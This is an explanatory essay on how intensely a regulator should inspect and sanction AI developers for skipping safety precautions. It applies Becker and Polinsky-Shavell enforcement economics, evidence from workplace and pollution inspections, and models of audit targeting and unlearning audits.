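# How intensely to enforce AI safety rules when firms differ in safety

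## What a safety regulator chooses, and how firms differ

AI safety rules require companies that build AI systems to take precautions, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. A regulator enforces the rules by looking for companies that skip the precautions and sanctioning the ones it catches. Enforcement intensity is how much the regulator spends on this search and the resulting probability of detection. Economists have studied how intensely to enforce tax, pollution and consumer protection rules. Higher intensity deters some companies from skipping precautions, but it also uses public money, takes up the time of companies that would have complied anyway, and can stop companies from taking risks that were worth taking.

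Suppose a regulator oversees ten AI developers. Eight take every precaution the law requires, and two skip some of the testing because it is expensive and delays their releases. The regulator spends $20 million a year, which pays for close inspections of four developers. When an inspected developer has committed a violation, inspectors find it three times in four. The regulator now wants another $20 million to inspect eight developers a year. Whether it should get the money depends mostly on what the two developers save by skipping tests, what harm they might do, and whether a higher chance of getting caught would lead them to comply.

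### What inspectors of AI developers do

Inspectors can read a developer's documents describing its tests and safeguards, run tests on the model itself (known as evaluations), audit the company with access to unpublished material, and follow up reports of incidents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which confirms a particular claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, from evaluation, which measures the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. The audits it proposes draw on model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

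Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor can rule out that the company is deceiving it about anything important. The first level matches current best practice, the top two are not yet feasible, and the cost rises with the level. Brundage and colleagues have private auditors in mind, but a government inspector faces the same trade-off between cost and assurance, since a cheap inspection leaves the inspector to trust much of what the developer says.

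The chance of catching a violation is the share of things inspected multiplied by the chance that the inspector finds a fault in what is inspected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a firm's 20 controls (safeguards the firm is supposed to operate) and spots a faulty one 80 per cent of the time. The chance of catching any given fault is then 8/20 × 0.8 = 0.32 in one audit, and 1 − 0.68³, or about 0.69, over three yearly audits. The book concludes that regulators should improve the finding rate or choose better what to check, rather than hire more auditors. This conclusion depends on cost, because automated checks can improve the finding rate almost for free. The arithmetic alone does not support it, since checking 16 controls would double the chance to 0.64, while a perfect finding rate would raise it only to 0.40. The three-year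 figure also assumes that the fault stays in place for three years. A developer's violation may begin and end with a single release, and Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's findings misleading within days or weeks.

### Instruments and symbols

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) describes four choices a government makes when it enforces a law. The government decides whether to punish anyone who causes harm or only those who fell short of a standard, what form the sanction takes, how large it is, and how likely violators are to face it. That likelihood depends on how much the government spends on finding violators and proving them liable.

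The AI safety rules described above set a standard and punish a developer for missing it, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, point out that punishing the dangerous act allows a smaller sanction, because the sanction only has to match the expected harm, not the full harm of an accident. This matters when the harm from an accident could exceed the firm's assets. But to set a standard, the regulator has to know which precautions are worth requiring. A regulator can also pay for safety. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), fines for accidents make unsafe conduct more expensive and subsidies make safety investment cheaper, though the subsidies need public funds.

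Six quantities describe the regulator's problem.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| G | Gain from cutting corners | What a firm saves or earns by skipping a required safety measure |
| H | Harm | The expected loss that the firm's unsafe conduct causes to others |
| p | Detection probability | The chance that a firm breaking a safety rule gets caught and sanctioned |
| F | Sanction | What a caught firm loses; the sanction cap is the most that the law or the firm's assets allow it to lose |
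| R | Inspector reward | What a government pays a private inspector per firm overseen, where it uses private inspectors |
| S | Safety subsidy | A payment or other advantage for an AI firm in return for safe conduct |

The expected sanction is p times F. A firm that cares only about money complies if the expected sanction is at least as large as its gain G from violating the rules, so the deterrence threshold is pF = G. Deterrence here means the effect of the threat on firms that respond to it, as distinct from catching firms that do not.

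For the ten developers, inspecting four out of ten with a finding rate of three in four gives p = 0.3. Doubling the budget raises p to 0.6. If a caught developer loses $100 million, the expected sanction rises from $30 million to $60 million. Suppose one of the two violators saves $45 million by skipping the tests and the other saves $200 million. With the larger budget, the first complies. The second still skips the tests, although the regulator now catches it twice as often and may then be able to make it repair the damage. The other eight developers behave as before.

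Whether this is a good use of $20 million depends on how we measure social welfare. Polinsky and Shavell measure it as the benefit people get from their conduct, minus what they spend to avoid doing harm, the harm they still do, and the cost of catching and sanctioning violators. The fine itself drops out because it only transfers money. Deterring the first violator therefore adds H − G before enforcement costs. If its expected harm was $60 million, society spends $20 million to gain $15 million. If the same violation had an expected harm of $500 million, society would gain $455 million for the same spending.

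Counting violations doesn't show how much enforcement is enough either. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) cites the US Federal Trade Commission, which in fiscal 1966 inspected 12,625 plants to see whether they labelled furs and textiles truthfully. It settled 213 cases, about one for every 59 plants, at a cost of $1,272,000 plus overhead. That ratio could mean that inspection was deterring nearly everyone, or that few manufacturers had much reason to mislabel their products. Stigler complained that the agency had no criterion for telling how much enforcement was enough, and that enforcement agencies ignore the costs they impose on the firms they regulate. In the AI case above, those costs would include the compliant developers' time.

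### Three ways in which firms differ

AI developers seem to differ a good deal in safety quality, meaning how safe their systems and practices are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, graded nine companies on 37 indicators. As Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades average the judgements of seven reviewers, who applied their own standards rather than legal ones. A company with a poor grade may be breaking no rule, so a regulator cannot use the index to work out how many firms comply. The index also combines differences that call for different responses.

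Firms differ first in what safety costs them. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, argued that people who break the law need not have different motives from anyone else, but face different benefits and costs. For an AI developer, the cost of a safety measure might depend on how many specialists it already employs, or how much money it would lose from a month's delay. The effect of raising the expected sanction depends on how many firms would gain an amount between the old sanction and the new one by skipping the measure. In the example, only one developer in ten had a gain in that range, of $45 million. If all ten had stood to save about that much, the same $20 million would have changed the conduct of all ten.

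A firm's G can also change with what other firms do. Brundage and colleagues worry that careful developers spend more on safety while less careful ones make similar claims and spend less, so buyers cannot reward the careful ones. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development, in some cases making a pause conditional on what competitors do. A firm that would pay for safety if it had no competitors may find it too expensive when it is racing them.

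Firms also differ in how much harm their systems could do. If a model that can help someone attack a power grid and a model that sorts invoices both miss the same test, the consequences could be very different. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, examined a regulator that knows how potential harm varies across firms but not how much harm any particular firm could do. It has to set one standard for all of them, and the best standard is the level of care that would suit a firm of average risk. Low-risk firms then take too much care and high-risk firms too little.

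Suppose that spending x million dollars on precautions reduces the chance of an accident to 1/(1 + x). A firm whose accident would do $4 million of harm should spend $1 million, since that minimizes the sum of precaution spending and expected harm. A firm whose accident would do $16 million of harm should spend $3 million. If there are equal numbers of each and the regulator cannot tell them apart, its best single standard is about $2.2 million. Enforcing that standard more strictly pushes the safer firms further above the $1 million they should spend, and gives the more dangerous firms no reason to spend more than $2.2 million. The regulator could reduce both problems by learning which firms are more dangerous, but not by inspecting more often.

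Firms also hold different beliefs about the risk. The reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* wrote that Mistral's leadership consistently downplays the risks of the most advanced systems, and sometimes dismisses them. Shavell extended his model to firms that misjudge risk by splitting the harm into a part that only the firm knows and a part that only the regulator knows. A firm that underestimates the second part takes too little care even if it expects to pay for accidents, and a required standard can correct this. Liability motivates a firm only as far as it believes accidents are likely, whereas a penalty for skipping a test motivates even a firm that thinks the test is pointless, provided it expects to get caught. Mistaken beliefs therefore strengthen the case for inspecting precautions directly. However, Shavell's extension assumes that the regulator has knowledge the firms lack. With advanced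 AI, the firms may often have knowledge the regulator lacks, since a developer can study its own unreleased models before any official does.

### Two complaints about penalising safe firms

People who say that enforcement penalises safe firms may mean either of two things. They may mean false alarms, where the regulator sanctions a firm that complied. Or they may mean overregulation, where the regulator restrains a firm whose conduct did more good than expected harm, even though the firm broke the rule or wanted to. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, use "overregulation" to describe regulators slowing companies down where the risks are low.

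A dispute from early 2026 shows how the two can differ. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law when it released its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's own safety framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that the model had reached that level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put in place the safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". If OpenAI was right, a fine would have been a false alarm. If the Midas Project was right, the violation was real, but establishing that would not show whether the missing safeguards would have prevented enough harm to be worth their cost.

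False alarms and overregulation also need different remedies. More accurate inspection reduces false alarms, but it does nothing for a firm that the rule should have left alone, and may make matters worse by catching that firm more reliably. In the model of Bova and colleagues, a detection rate can be too high because past a certain point it deters risk-taking that society would have preferred. Overregulation calls for a different standard, or for a sanction whose expected value equals the harm, so that a firm with G above H can go ahead and pay.

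This assumes that the firm's gain should count. Becker counted offenders' gains as a benefit to society, but Stigler doubted that society values what a murderer or an arsonist gets from the crime. An AI developer that skips a test is a less extreme case, because an earlier release may be useful to its customers. But some of what the developer earns by being first comes at a rival's expense, and that part is no gain to society. So a firm whose G is greater than H may still be one the regulator should restrain.

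### Where the analysis comes from

Much of this reasoning goes back to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) that a punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence, must grow as it becomes less certain, and should be no greater than those ends require. Polinsky and Shavell describe the subject as essentially dormant among economists from then until 1968, when Becker put the problem in mathematical form and made the probability of detection something for the state to choose. He asked "how many offenses should be permitted and how many offenders should go unpunished?" Several hundred articles followed, among them Stigler's on the incentives of enforcement agencies and Shavell's on regulators who cannot see which firms are dangerous. Formal work on AI came much later. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled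 developers racing to be first and found that regulation improves welfare under some combinations of risk and speed and can reduce it under others. Bova and colleagues added private inspectors to a model of this kind in 2023. By 2026 Brundage and colleagues had set out what a thorough audit of a developer would involve, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* had combined audits, fines and subsidies in a single model. That model assumes a well-designed audit, backed by large enough fines, at a fixed administrative cost to the regulator, so it leaves out the choice of how much to spend on inspection.

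## How much to spend on detection

A regulator should keep adding to its inspection budget as long as the next million dollars prevents more than a million dollars of loss. Becker formalized this idea by looking for the levels of spending and punishment that minimize society's total loss from violations. He observed that the state could nearly eliminate violations by making conviction almost certain and setting the punishment above any possible gain. But catching and punishing people costs money, and past some point it may cost more than the harm from the remaining violations. Polinsky and Shavell worked out where that point lies.

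### The spending rule

Let e be the amount a regulator spends and p(e) the detection probability it gets for the money. Every firm would do the same expected harm H by breaking a safety rule, but G varies from firm to firm. Only firms with G above pF violate, so social welfare is the sum of G − H over those firms, minus e. If z(G) is the density of firms at each level of gain, then

W = ∫ (G − H) z(G) dG − e,

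where the integral runs from pF upwards.

Now suppose the regulator spends one more dollar. The detection probability rises by p′(e), and the expected sanction by F × p′(e). Some firms had gains just above the old expected sanction and now comply. There are z(pF) × F × p′(e) of them. Each gives up a gain of almost exactly pF, since it was already close to complying, and spares everyone else a harm of H. Welfare therefore rises by H − pF for each firm that switches. The regulator should stop when the total is worth no more than the dollar it spent:

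(H − pF) × z(pF) × F × p′(e) = 1.

This is Polinsky and Shavell's condition for the best level of spending. It can hold only if H − pF is positive, so the best expected sanction is lower than the harm. If a regulator raised pF to H, the last firm it deterred would have gained as much from violating as everyone else would have lost. Deterring that firm would bring society no net benefit, and the inspections needed to deter it would cost money.

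Suppose 100 firms have gains from violating spread evenly from $0 to $10 million, so ten firms fall in each $1 million band. A violation does $8 million of expected harm, a caught firm loses $20 million, and each percentage point of detection costs $1 million a year. An extra point raises the expected sanction by $200,000, which deters two more firms. The first point deters two firms that had almost nothing to gain and saves society nearly $16 million. At 37 per cent detection, the next two firms gain about $7.5 million each, so deterring them saves about $1 million in total, equal to the cost of the extra point. If p is the probability of detection, solving 2 × (8 − 20p) = 1 gives a best value of 37.5 per cent.

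At 37.5 per cent detection, about 25 firms still violate the rules. Twenty of them gain more than the $8 million of harm each causes, so on this accounting society is better off letting them carry on. The other five gain between $7.5 million and $8 million each, slightly less than the harm they cause. Deterring those five would avoid a net loss of $1.25 million, but the extra 2.5 percentage points of detection would cost $2.5 million. Compared with no enforcement, 37.5 per cent detection leaves society about $281 million better off after paying for inspections. Deterring all 100 firms would take 50 per cent detection and leave society about $31 million worse off than at 37.5 per cent.

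The answer changes if violators' gains do not count as a benefit, as Stigler thought they sometimes should not. Polinsky and Shavell accept that society would then want more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence. In the example, the regulator should then raise detection to 50 per cent, where nobody violates, because each extra percentage point up to that level would save $16 million.

A large enough harm has the same effect. If each violation did more than $10.5 million of harm, it would be worth deterring even the firm with the most to gain, and the best detection probability would again be 50 per cent. Raising the harm to $100 million or $1 billion would not change this, because there would be no firms left to deter. So the possibility of an AI catastrophe may justify enough inspection to deter every firm that responds to the threat of a sanction, but it does not by itself justify more.

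### High fines and rare inspections

So far the sanction has stayed at $20 million, but a regulator that could also choose the sanction might save a good deal of money. If firms care only about the expected sanction, halving p and doubling F leaves their conduct unchanged and makes enforcement cheaper. Repeating the step would save money again, and Becker concluded that society's loss would be lowest with detection close to zero and a punishment high enough to compensate. Polinsky and Shavell prove that when fines have an upper limit, the best fine is at that limit. If a fine is below the limit, the state can raise it and cut spending on detection so that p times F stays the same. Everyone behaves as before and the state spends less, so the lower fine cannot have been the best one. For example, a regulator could produce an expected sanction of $6 million with 30 per cent detection and a $20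 million sanction, at a cost of $30 million a year, or with 1 per cent detection and a $600 million sanction, at a cost of $1 million a year.

In practice the sanction cap limits how far a regulator can go in this direction. The table shows the best policy for the 100 firms under three caps.

| Sanction cap | Best detection probability | Annual spending | Expected sanction | Firms that still violate |
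|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 70% | $70 million | $7 million | 30 |
| $20 million | 37.5% | $37.5 million | $7.5 million | 25 |
| $40 million | about 19% | about $19 million | $7.75 million | about 23 |

Raising the cap on penalties from $10 million to $40 million cuts the best detection budget by nearly three quarters and still deters more firms. If the cap were $5 million, no amount of inspection would deter a firm that gained $6 million by violating the rules.

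Risk aversion also weakens the case for enormous fines. A risk-averse person would rather face a likely small loss than an unlikely ruinous one, even if the average loss is the same. Polinsky and Shavell show that a very high fine therefore harms violators by exposing them to that risk, so the best fine may be below the maximum. This applies mainly to laws that punish anyone who does harm. When a law punishes only those who miss a standard, most people can avoid the risk by complying, so the argument for the highest possible fine still holds unless inspectors make mistakes. AI safety rules are mostly standards, so risk aversion counts against enormous fines mainly where there is a real possibility of wrongly penalizing firms that comply.

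Firms may also respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the size of the penalty. Becker cited estimates for seven US felonies in which the probability of conviction usually affected crime more than the punishment did. If AI developers behaved the same way, a regulator that halved the chance of detection and doubled the fine would see more violations. It isn't clear that they do, since a company's lawyers may weigh a small chance of a large fine more calmly than a burglar weighs a prison sentence.

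Finally, sanctions can be expensive to impose. A prison sentence, unlike a fine, costs the taxpayer as well as the prisoner. An order to withdraw an AI model would probably fall in between, because the developer's customers would lose the use of it. Even fines cost more to collect as they get larger. Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, point out that people fight bigger fines harder, for instance by hiding assets, and that this lowers the best fine. Bigger fines also give violators more reason to avoid detection, so p may fall as F rises. A developer that stood to lose $600 million could sensibly spend tens of millions on lawyers or on keeping evidence from inspectors.

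Polinsky and Shavell surveyed the field in 2005 and found that actual fines were far below any of these limits. Monetary sanctions on corporations averaged 33 per cent of the harm the corporations had caused, and fines for breaking health and safety rules were often tiny next to company assets. They thought governments could double many fines, inspect less and keep the same deterrence, but also that deterrence was often too weak to begin with. A regulator therefore can't justify its current level of enforcement just because the best policy leaves some violations undeterred.

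### The cost of prosecuting violators

The $1 million per point in the example pays for looking for violations. Prosecution costs extra, but only when there is a violator to prosecute. Polinsky and Shavell (1990, published in a journal in 1992) call the first cost fixed and the second variable. If the detection probability p is given and fines cost nothing to impose, the best fine for a harm H is H/p, which makes the expected fine equal to the harm. If each fine costs the state an amount k to impose, the best fine is H/p + k.

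In their example, a polluter does $10,000 of harm, the state catches half of all polluters, and imposing a fine costs the state $3,000. The fine should be $23,000. A polluter then pays $11,500 on average, which covers the $10,000 of harm and the $1,500 the state spends on average to impose the fine. The fine does not include the cost of testing the water, because the state would have tested it anyway.

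Variable costs have a less obvious effect on how much to inspect. A higher detection rate means the state prosecutes a larger share of violators, which raises these costs, but it also leaves fewer violators to prosecute, which lowers them. Polinsky and Shavell show that a small variable cost k can raise or lower the best detection probability, and that a large enough k makes all enforcement wasteful.

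The second result assumes that some people will violate the rules however high the expected fine. That assumption fails in the example, because no firm gains more than $10 million from a violation and a high enough expected fine would deter them all. If prosecuting a caught firm cost $1 million, the best detection probability would rise slightly, from 37.5 to about 39 per cent. If it cost $6 million, the regulator would do best to raise the probability to 50 per cent, at which no firm would violate the rules.

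### When deterrence already works

Firms' gains may be much more similar than in the example so far. Suppose that 80 of the 100 firms would gain $2 million each by violating and the other 20 would gain $6 million each. The harm, the sanction and the cost of detection are the same as before. A 10 per cent chance of detection produces an expected sanction of $2 million, which is enough to make the 80 firms comply. This costs $10 million and saves society 80 × (8 − 2) = $480 million. Raising the chance to 30 per cent makes the other 20 comply as well. This costs a further $20 million and saves a further 20 × (8 − 6) = $40 million. The regulator should therefore choose 30 per cent, and nobody violates.

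Raising detection from 10 per cent deters no more firms until it reaches 30 per cent. A regulator that raised it to only 25 per cent would spend $15 million without changing any firm's conduct. If each percentage point cost more than $2 million, the increase to 30 per cent would not be worth it, and the regulator should stay at 10 per cent and accept 20 violators. Spending more to go above 30 per cent deters no one else. Polinsky and Shavell reach a similar conclusion about standards backed by prison sentences. The expected sentence should be just high enough to make people meet the standard, because if it were higher, the state could spend less on detection without changing anyone's behaviour.

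As with the ten developers, the effect of more inspection depends on how many firms have gains just above the expected sanction, so the total number of violators is a poor guide to it. The same 20 firms violate at 11 per cent detection and at 29 per cent, but one more percentage point deters none of them at 11 per cent and all of them at 29 per cent. When gains are evenly spread, 25 firms violate at 37.5 per cent and another point deters two.

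Once detection is at 30 per cent and every firm complies, the regulator should keep it there. Raising it to 40 per cent would cost $10 million a year and would not prevent any more violations. Cutting it by one point, even though inspectors never find anything, would save $1 million but lead 20 firms to start violating, at a net loss to society of $40 million. Cutting it to below 10 per cent would bring back the other 80 violators too.

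The regulator should, however, aim a little above 30 per cent, because falling short costs much more than overshooting. Suppose the true detection probability is equally likely to be anywhere within three percentage points of the planned one. Each extra point of planned detection, up to 33 per cent, then lowers the chance of falling short by about 17 percentage points, or one-sixth. That is worth a sixth of $40 million, or about $6.7 million, and costs $1 million, so the regulator should plan for 33 per cent. It may want a wider margin if firms' gains are likely to change. If the 20 firms' gain rose from $6 million to $7 million, for example because a competitor was about to release a rival model, it would take 35 per cent to deter them.

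A regulator will find it hard to locate the threshold from its own records. When every firm complies, it records no violations whether detection is at 30 per cent or 50 per cent. It could cut detection one percentage point at a time. This works fairly well if gains are evenly spread, because violations rise by two firms per point, but if gains are clustered, violations stay at zero and then jump to 20. It would be safer to estimate the gains directly, from the cost of the required tests and the money a developer loses by delaying a release.

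Spending above the threshold can still be useful if some firms ignore the threat, perhaps because their managers are sure that inspectors won't find anything, and inspectors can stop those firms' violations before they do harm. With one such firm among the 100, an extra percentage point of detection is worth at most 1 per cent of the harm its violation would do. That is at most $80,000 if the harm is $8 million, which is far less than the point costs, but up to $5 million if the harm is $500 million. For very dangerous systems, the case for spending above the threshold therefore depends on whether such firms exist and whether inspectors would catch them in time.

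### What extra inspections have achieved

The best evidence on extra inspections comes from pollution and workplace safety. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with an environmental regulator in India. The experiment doubled the inspection rate for a treatment group of industrial plants, with the extra inspections assigned at random. The plants' compliance with emission standards improved only slightly, and the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose.

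Normally this regulator concentrated on the plants it thought were dirtiest. Half of all plants got less than one visit a year, while the worst might get ten. Duflo and colleagues fitted a model to the experiment and estimated that the regulator's own inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This result bears on how much to spend as well as on which firms to inspect. Doubling the inspection rate did little when the extra visits went to plants at random. Most of those plants may have been far from the threshold, either because they were already clean enough or because they had too much to gain from polluting. The extra visits also may not have made a penalty much more likely.

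Workplace inspections in California had a larger effect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces that the state's safety agency had randomly picked for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95 per cent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 per cent). The cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent, with a very wide interval of 8.3 to 51.3 per cent. There was no evidence that the inspections reduced employment or sales, or put firms out of business.

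The comparison is a little weaker than a randomised trial. According to the Department of Labor's review of the study, Levine and colleagues did not have the list from which the agency drew its random picks, so they built a comparison group from firms in the same industry and region with at least ten employees and no inspection in the previous two years. The review therefore rates the evidence as moderate, although it notes that injuries had followed similar trends in the two groups before the inspections.

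The same researchers later studied a federal programme that did use a lottery. It covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010, drawn from those with the highest injury rates, often two to four times the national average. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, reports that being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 per cent over four years. The result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Only about 80 per cent of the chosen workplaces were inspected, and the estimate for those was 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection. The foundation calls this figure conservative because, over the following three years, inspectors also visited 24 per cent of the workplaces that had not been chosen. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine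 and Toffel, 2023) estimates the effect at 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, or 9 per cent.

The agency spent about $3,400 on each inspection in this programme. If we use the lower estimate of serious injuries prevented, that is about $4,250 per injury, and if we use the higher one, about $1,400. Both look like good value, even allowing for employers' costs, which these figures leave out.

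Other studies support this, though with considerable uncertainty. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled research from Europe and North America and found that inspected workplaces had a 25 per cent lower risk of injury than uninspected ones, with a confidence interval from 3 to 43 per cent. It also cites earlier reviews in which the first visit to a workplace improved compliance the most. If the same is true of AI developers, inspecting a developer for the first time will tend to achieve more than inspecting another for the second time.

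None of the workplace studies measures deterrence in quite Becker's sense. They compare workplaces that inspectors visited with workplaces they could have visited but didn't. Both groups faced the threat of inspection, so the comparison doesn't show what the threat achieved. If the threat had already made every employer comply, the studies would have found no effect, and someone might have concluded that inspection was useless. The studies measure how employers respond to an actual visit, for example by fixing a hazard they hadn't noticed or by deciding that another visit is more likely than they had thought. A regulator can't use them to estimate how many firms would start violating the rules if it inspected less.

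### Choosing how hard to audit an AI model

There is little comparable evidence on AI, but *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models the intensity of AI audits as a choice. The auditor in the paper tries to catch companies that do a poor job of removing the influence of personal data from their AI models. European and Chinese law lets people ask a company to delete their data, but a model trained on the data still carries its influence after the company has removed it from storage. Machine unlearning methods try to remove that influence without the expense of retraining the model from scratch. They also tend to make the model perform worse, so companies have a reason to do the job badly.

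The company chooses how thoroughly to remove the data. A number ε measures how much influence the data may still have, with zero meaning complete removal. The auditor chooses how many tests to run, m, at a cost of c each. Because unlearning is statistical, even a good test can miss an incomplete deletion. Lin and colleagues assume the chance of a miss is e^(−ε), so weaker removal is easier to detect. If failing any one test counts as a violation and the tests are independent, the auditor detects the violation with probability 1 − e^(−mε).

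The auditor should keep testing as long as another test adds more to the expected fine than it costs. That means running m = ln(Fε/c)/ε tests if Fε is greater than c, and none otherwise. Suppose the fine, F, is $10 million and each test costs c = $100,000. If ε is 0.1, the auditor should run about 23 tests, and will catch the company 90 per cent of the time. If ε is 0.5, it should run about eight, and will catch the company 98 per cent of the time.

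The auditor can thus do less work when the violation is worse. Lin and colleagues find that as deletion requests increase, full compliance damages the model more, and the company removes data less thoroughly. Past a certain point, the auditor's best response is to run fewer tests. They consider this consistent with recent reductions in auditing in China while deletion requests were growing. Fewer inspections therefore don't always mean that a regulator has become lax, although in this case the people who asked for deletion are still worse off.

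The rule resembles Polinsky and Shavell's, except that it counts revenue from fines as a benefit. The auditor in this model also cares about thorough deletion, but it chooses m in secret, so the company cannot react to the choice, and revenue from fines is the only benefit the auditor can gain by testing. The auditor therefore runs no tests when the expected fine would not cover their cost, even if the people whose data remains in the model suffer a great deal.

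The company in this model responds gradually, unlike the clustered firms, and no detection rate makes it suddenly comply in full. Each extra test makes it remove the data a little more thoroughly, but adds less than the one before. Higher fines have the same diminishing effect.

An auditor does better by announcing the number of tests in advance than by keeping it secret, because the company takes the announcement into account if it believes the auditor will run them. Lin and colleagues prove that announcing the number always makes auditing more cost-effective. In their simulations, it raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549 per cent over an existing benchmark method, and the company's by up to 75 per cent. The 2,549 per cent figure may mostly reflect how low the auditor's payoff was under the benchmark.

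Additional testing probably helps less than the model predicts. The model assumes tests fail independently, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that tests of the same AI model may make correlated errors. If all 23 tests in the example had the same blind spot, the auditor would learn little from running the last 20.

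## Inspecting some firms more than others

A regulator that inspects every firm at the same rate has to set that rate high enough to deter the firms that gain most from breaking the rules, though the rest need much less. In the example with 80 firms that gain $2 million each and 20 that gain $6 million each, the 80 low-gain firms comply at 10 per cent detection and the 20 high-gain firms at 30 per cent. Each percentage point of detection costs $10,000 per firm, or $1 million across all 100, so inspecting everyone at 30 per cent costs $30 million. Inspecting the low-gain firms at 10 per cent costs $8 million and the high-gain firms at 30 per cent costs $6 million, so full compliance costs only $14 million. The other $16 million doesn't change any firm's conduct, but to save it the regulator has to know which firms gain more from breaking the rules.

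### Mistakes in sorting

Suppose the regulator mistakenly puts one of the 20 high-gain firms in the lightly inspected group. It spends $200,000 less on inspecting that firm, but the firm now violates the rules, at a net loss to society of $2 million. Each such mistake costs $1.8 million, so nine cost $16.2 million and cancel the saving from lighter inspections. A regulator that would misplace nine of the 20 therefore has no reason to prefer targeting over inspecting every firm at 30 per cent.

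The opposite mistake, putting a low-gain firm in the strict group, is much cheaper. The firm would comply anyway, so the regulator wastes $200,000 on inspecting it. The regulator should therefore put a firm in the strict group if there is more than a one in ten chance that it is a high-gain firm. If the regulator knows nothing about individual firms, each has a one in five chance of being high-gain, so they should all go in the strict group.

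Sorting firms is harder to justify when violations do more harm. If a violation did $500 million of harm rather than $8 million, wrongly giving one firm light inspection would cost society about $494 million. Strict inspection would then be worthwhile even if the firm had only a one in 2,500 chance of needing it. A regulator will rarely have enough evidence to show that the chance is lower than that for a developer of very dangerous systems, so light inspection makes more sense for firms whose violations would do moderate harm.

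### Firms that pretend to need less inspection

Firms may also try to get into the lightly inspected group. A high-gain firm there could violate the rules, gain $6 million and expect to lose only $2 million in sanctions, so it would pay up to $4 million to look like a low-gain firm. If all 20 high-gain firms succeeded, the regulator would spend only $10 million on inspections, but the 20 violations would cost society another $40 million. That $50 million total exceeds the $30 million cost of inspecting everyone strictly.

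The risk depends on what the regulator sorts firms by. A developer can easily write a longer safety policy but would probably find it harder to disguise how much computing power it uses. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, study decision-makers who score people on characteristics those people can fake. In their example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, or misreport assets at a cost of 0.2 and lose a further 2 if caught. If the lender catches 5 per cent of false reports, lying costs 0.3 on average and the applicant lies. If it catches 40 per cent, lying costs 1.0 and the applicant earns the credential. A lender that checks often enough can therefore keep using a characteristic that is informative but easy to fake.

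An AI regulator could likewise check firms' claims to be low-gain, but this saves money only if checking a claim is cheaper than inspecting the firm. If the sanction for lying is $20 million, the regulator has to catch 20 per cent of false claims to cancel the $4 million benefit of lying. If each check cost as much as an inspection, checking 20 per cent of the 80 low-gain firms would cost $16 million, the entire saving from sorting.

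In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) work out how often to check each kind of claim when people lie whenever they gain from it. One of their examples is a US benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets, where the agency can verify only some applications. Their algorithm quickly finds audit rates as close to the best as the agency wants, even if applicants respond in the way that is worst for the agency. There may be no exact best rate. For example, a firm that gains $2 million from violating is indifferent between complying and violating when the chance of detection is exactly 10 per cent. A regulator that expects the worst must therefore go slightly above 10 per cent, but a rate slightly lower than the one it picks would still deter the firm and cost less.

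Das and colleagues also find that the agency gains nothing by waiting to see everyone's claims before it sets the rates. They assume that no individual is large enough to affect the overall pattern of claims, which would not be true of a handful of large AI developers.

### Sorting by past record

The most familiar way to sort firms is by whether inspectors have caught them before. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington used this idea to explain what economists now call the Harrington paradox, a puzzle about US environmental enforcement. Regulators inspected rarely and seldom fined the violators they found, so a firm that compared the cost of compliance with the expected fine should usually have violated the rules. Yet compliance was fairly high.

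In Harrington's model, the regulator keeps a lenient group and a strict group. It moves a firm to the strict group after catching it in a violation, and may move it back after an inspection finds it complying. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, give a numerical version:

| | Lenient group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
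| Chance of inspection each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine | 10 | 150 |
| Cost of complying | 200 | 200 |

A firm that thought only about the current period would violate in both groups. But a firm that complies in the strict group has a 50 per cent chance of being inspected and, if inspected, a 90 per cent chance of release. It therefore has a 45 per cent chance of returning to the lenient group, where violating costs little. If the firm discounts future costs by 10 per cent a period, that chance is worth about 112. The net cost of complying is then about 88, which is less than the expected fine of 150, so the firm complies while it is in the strict group and violates again after it is released.

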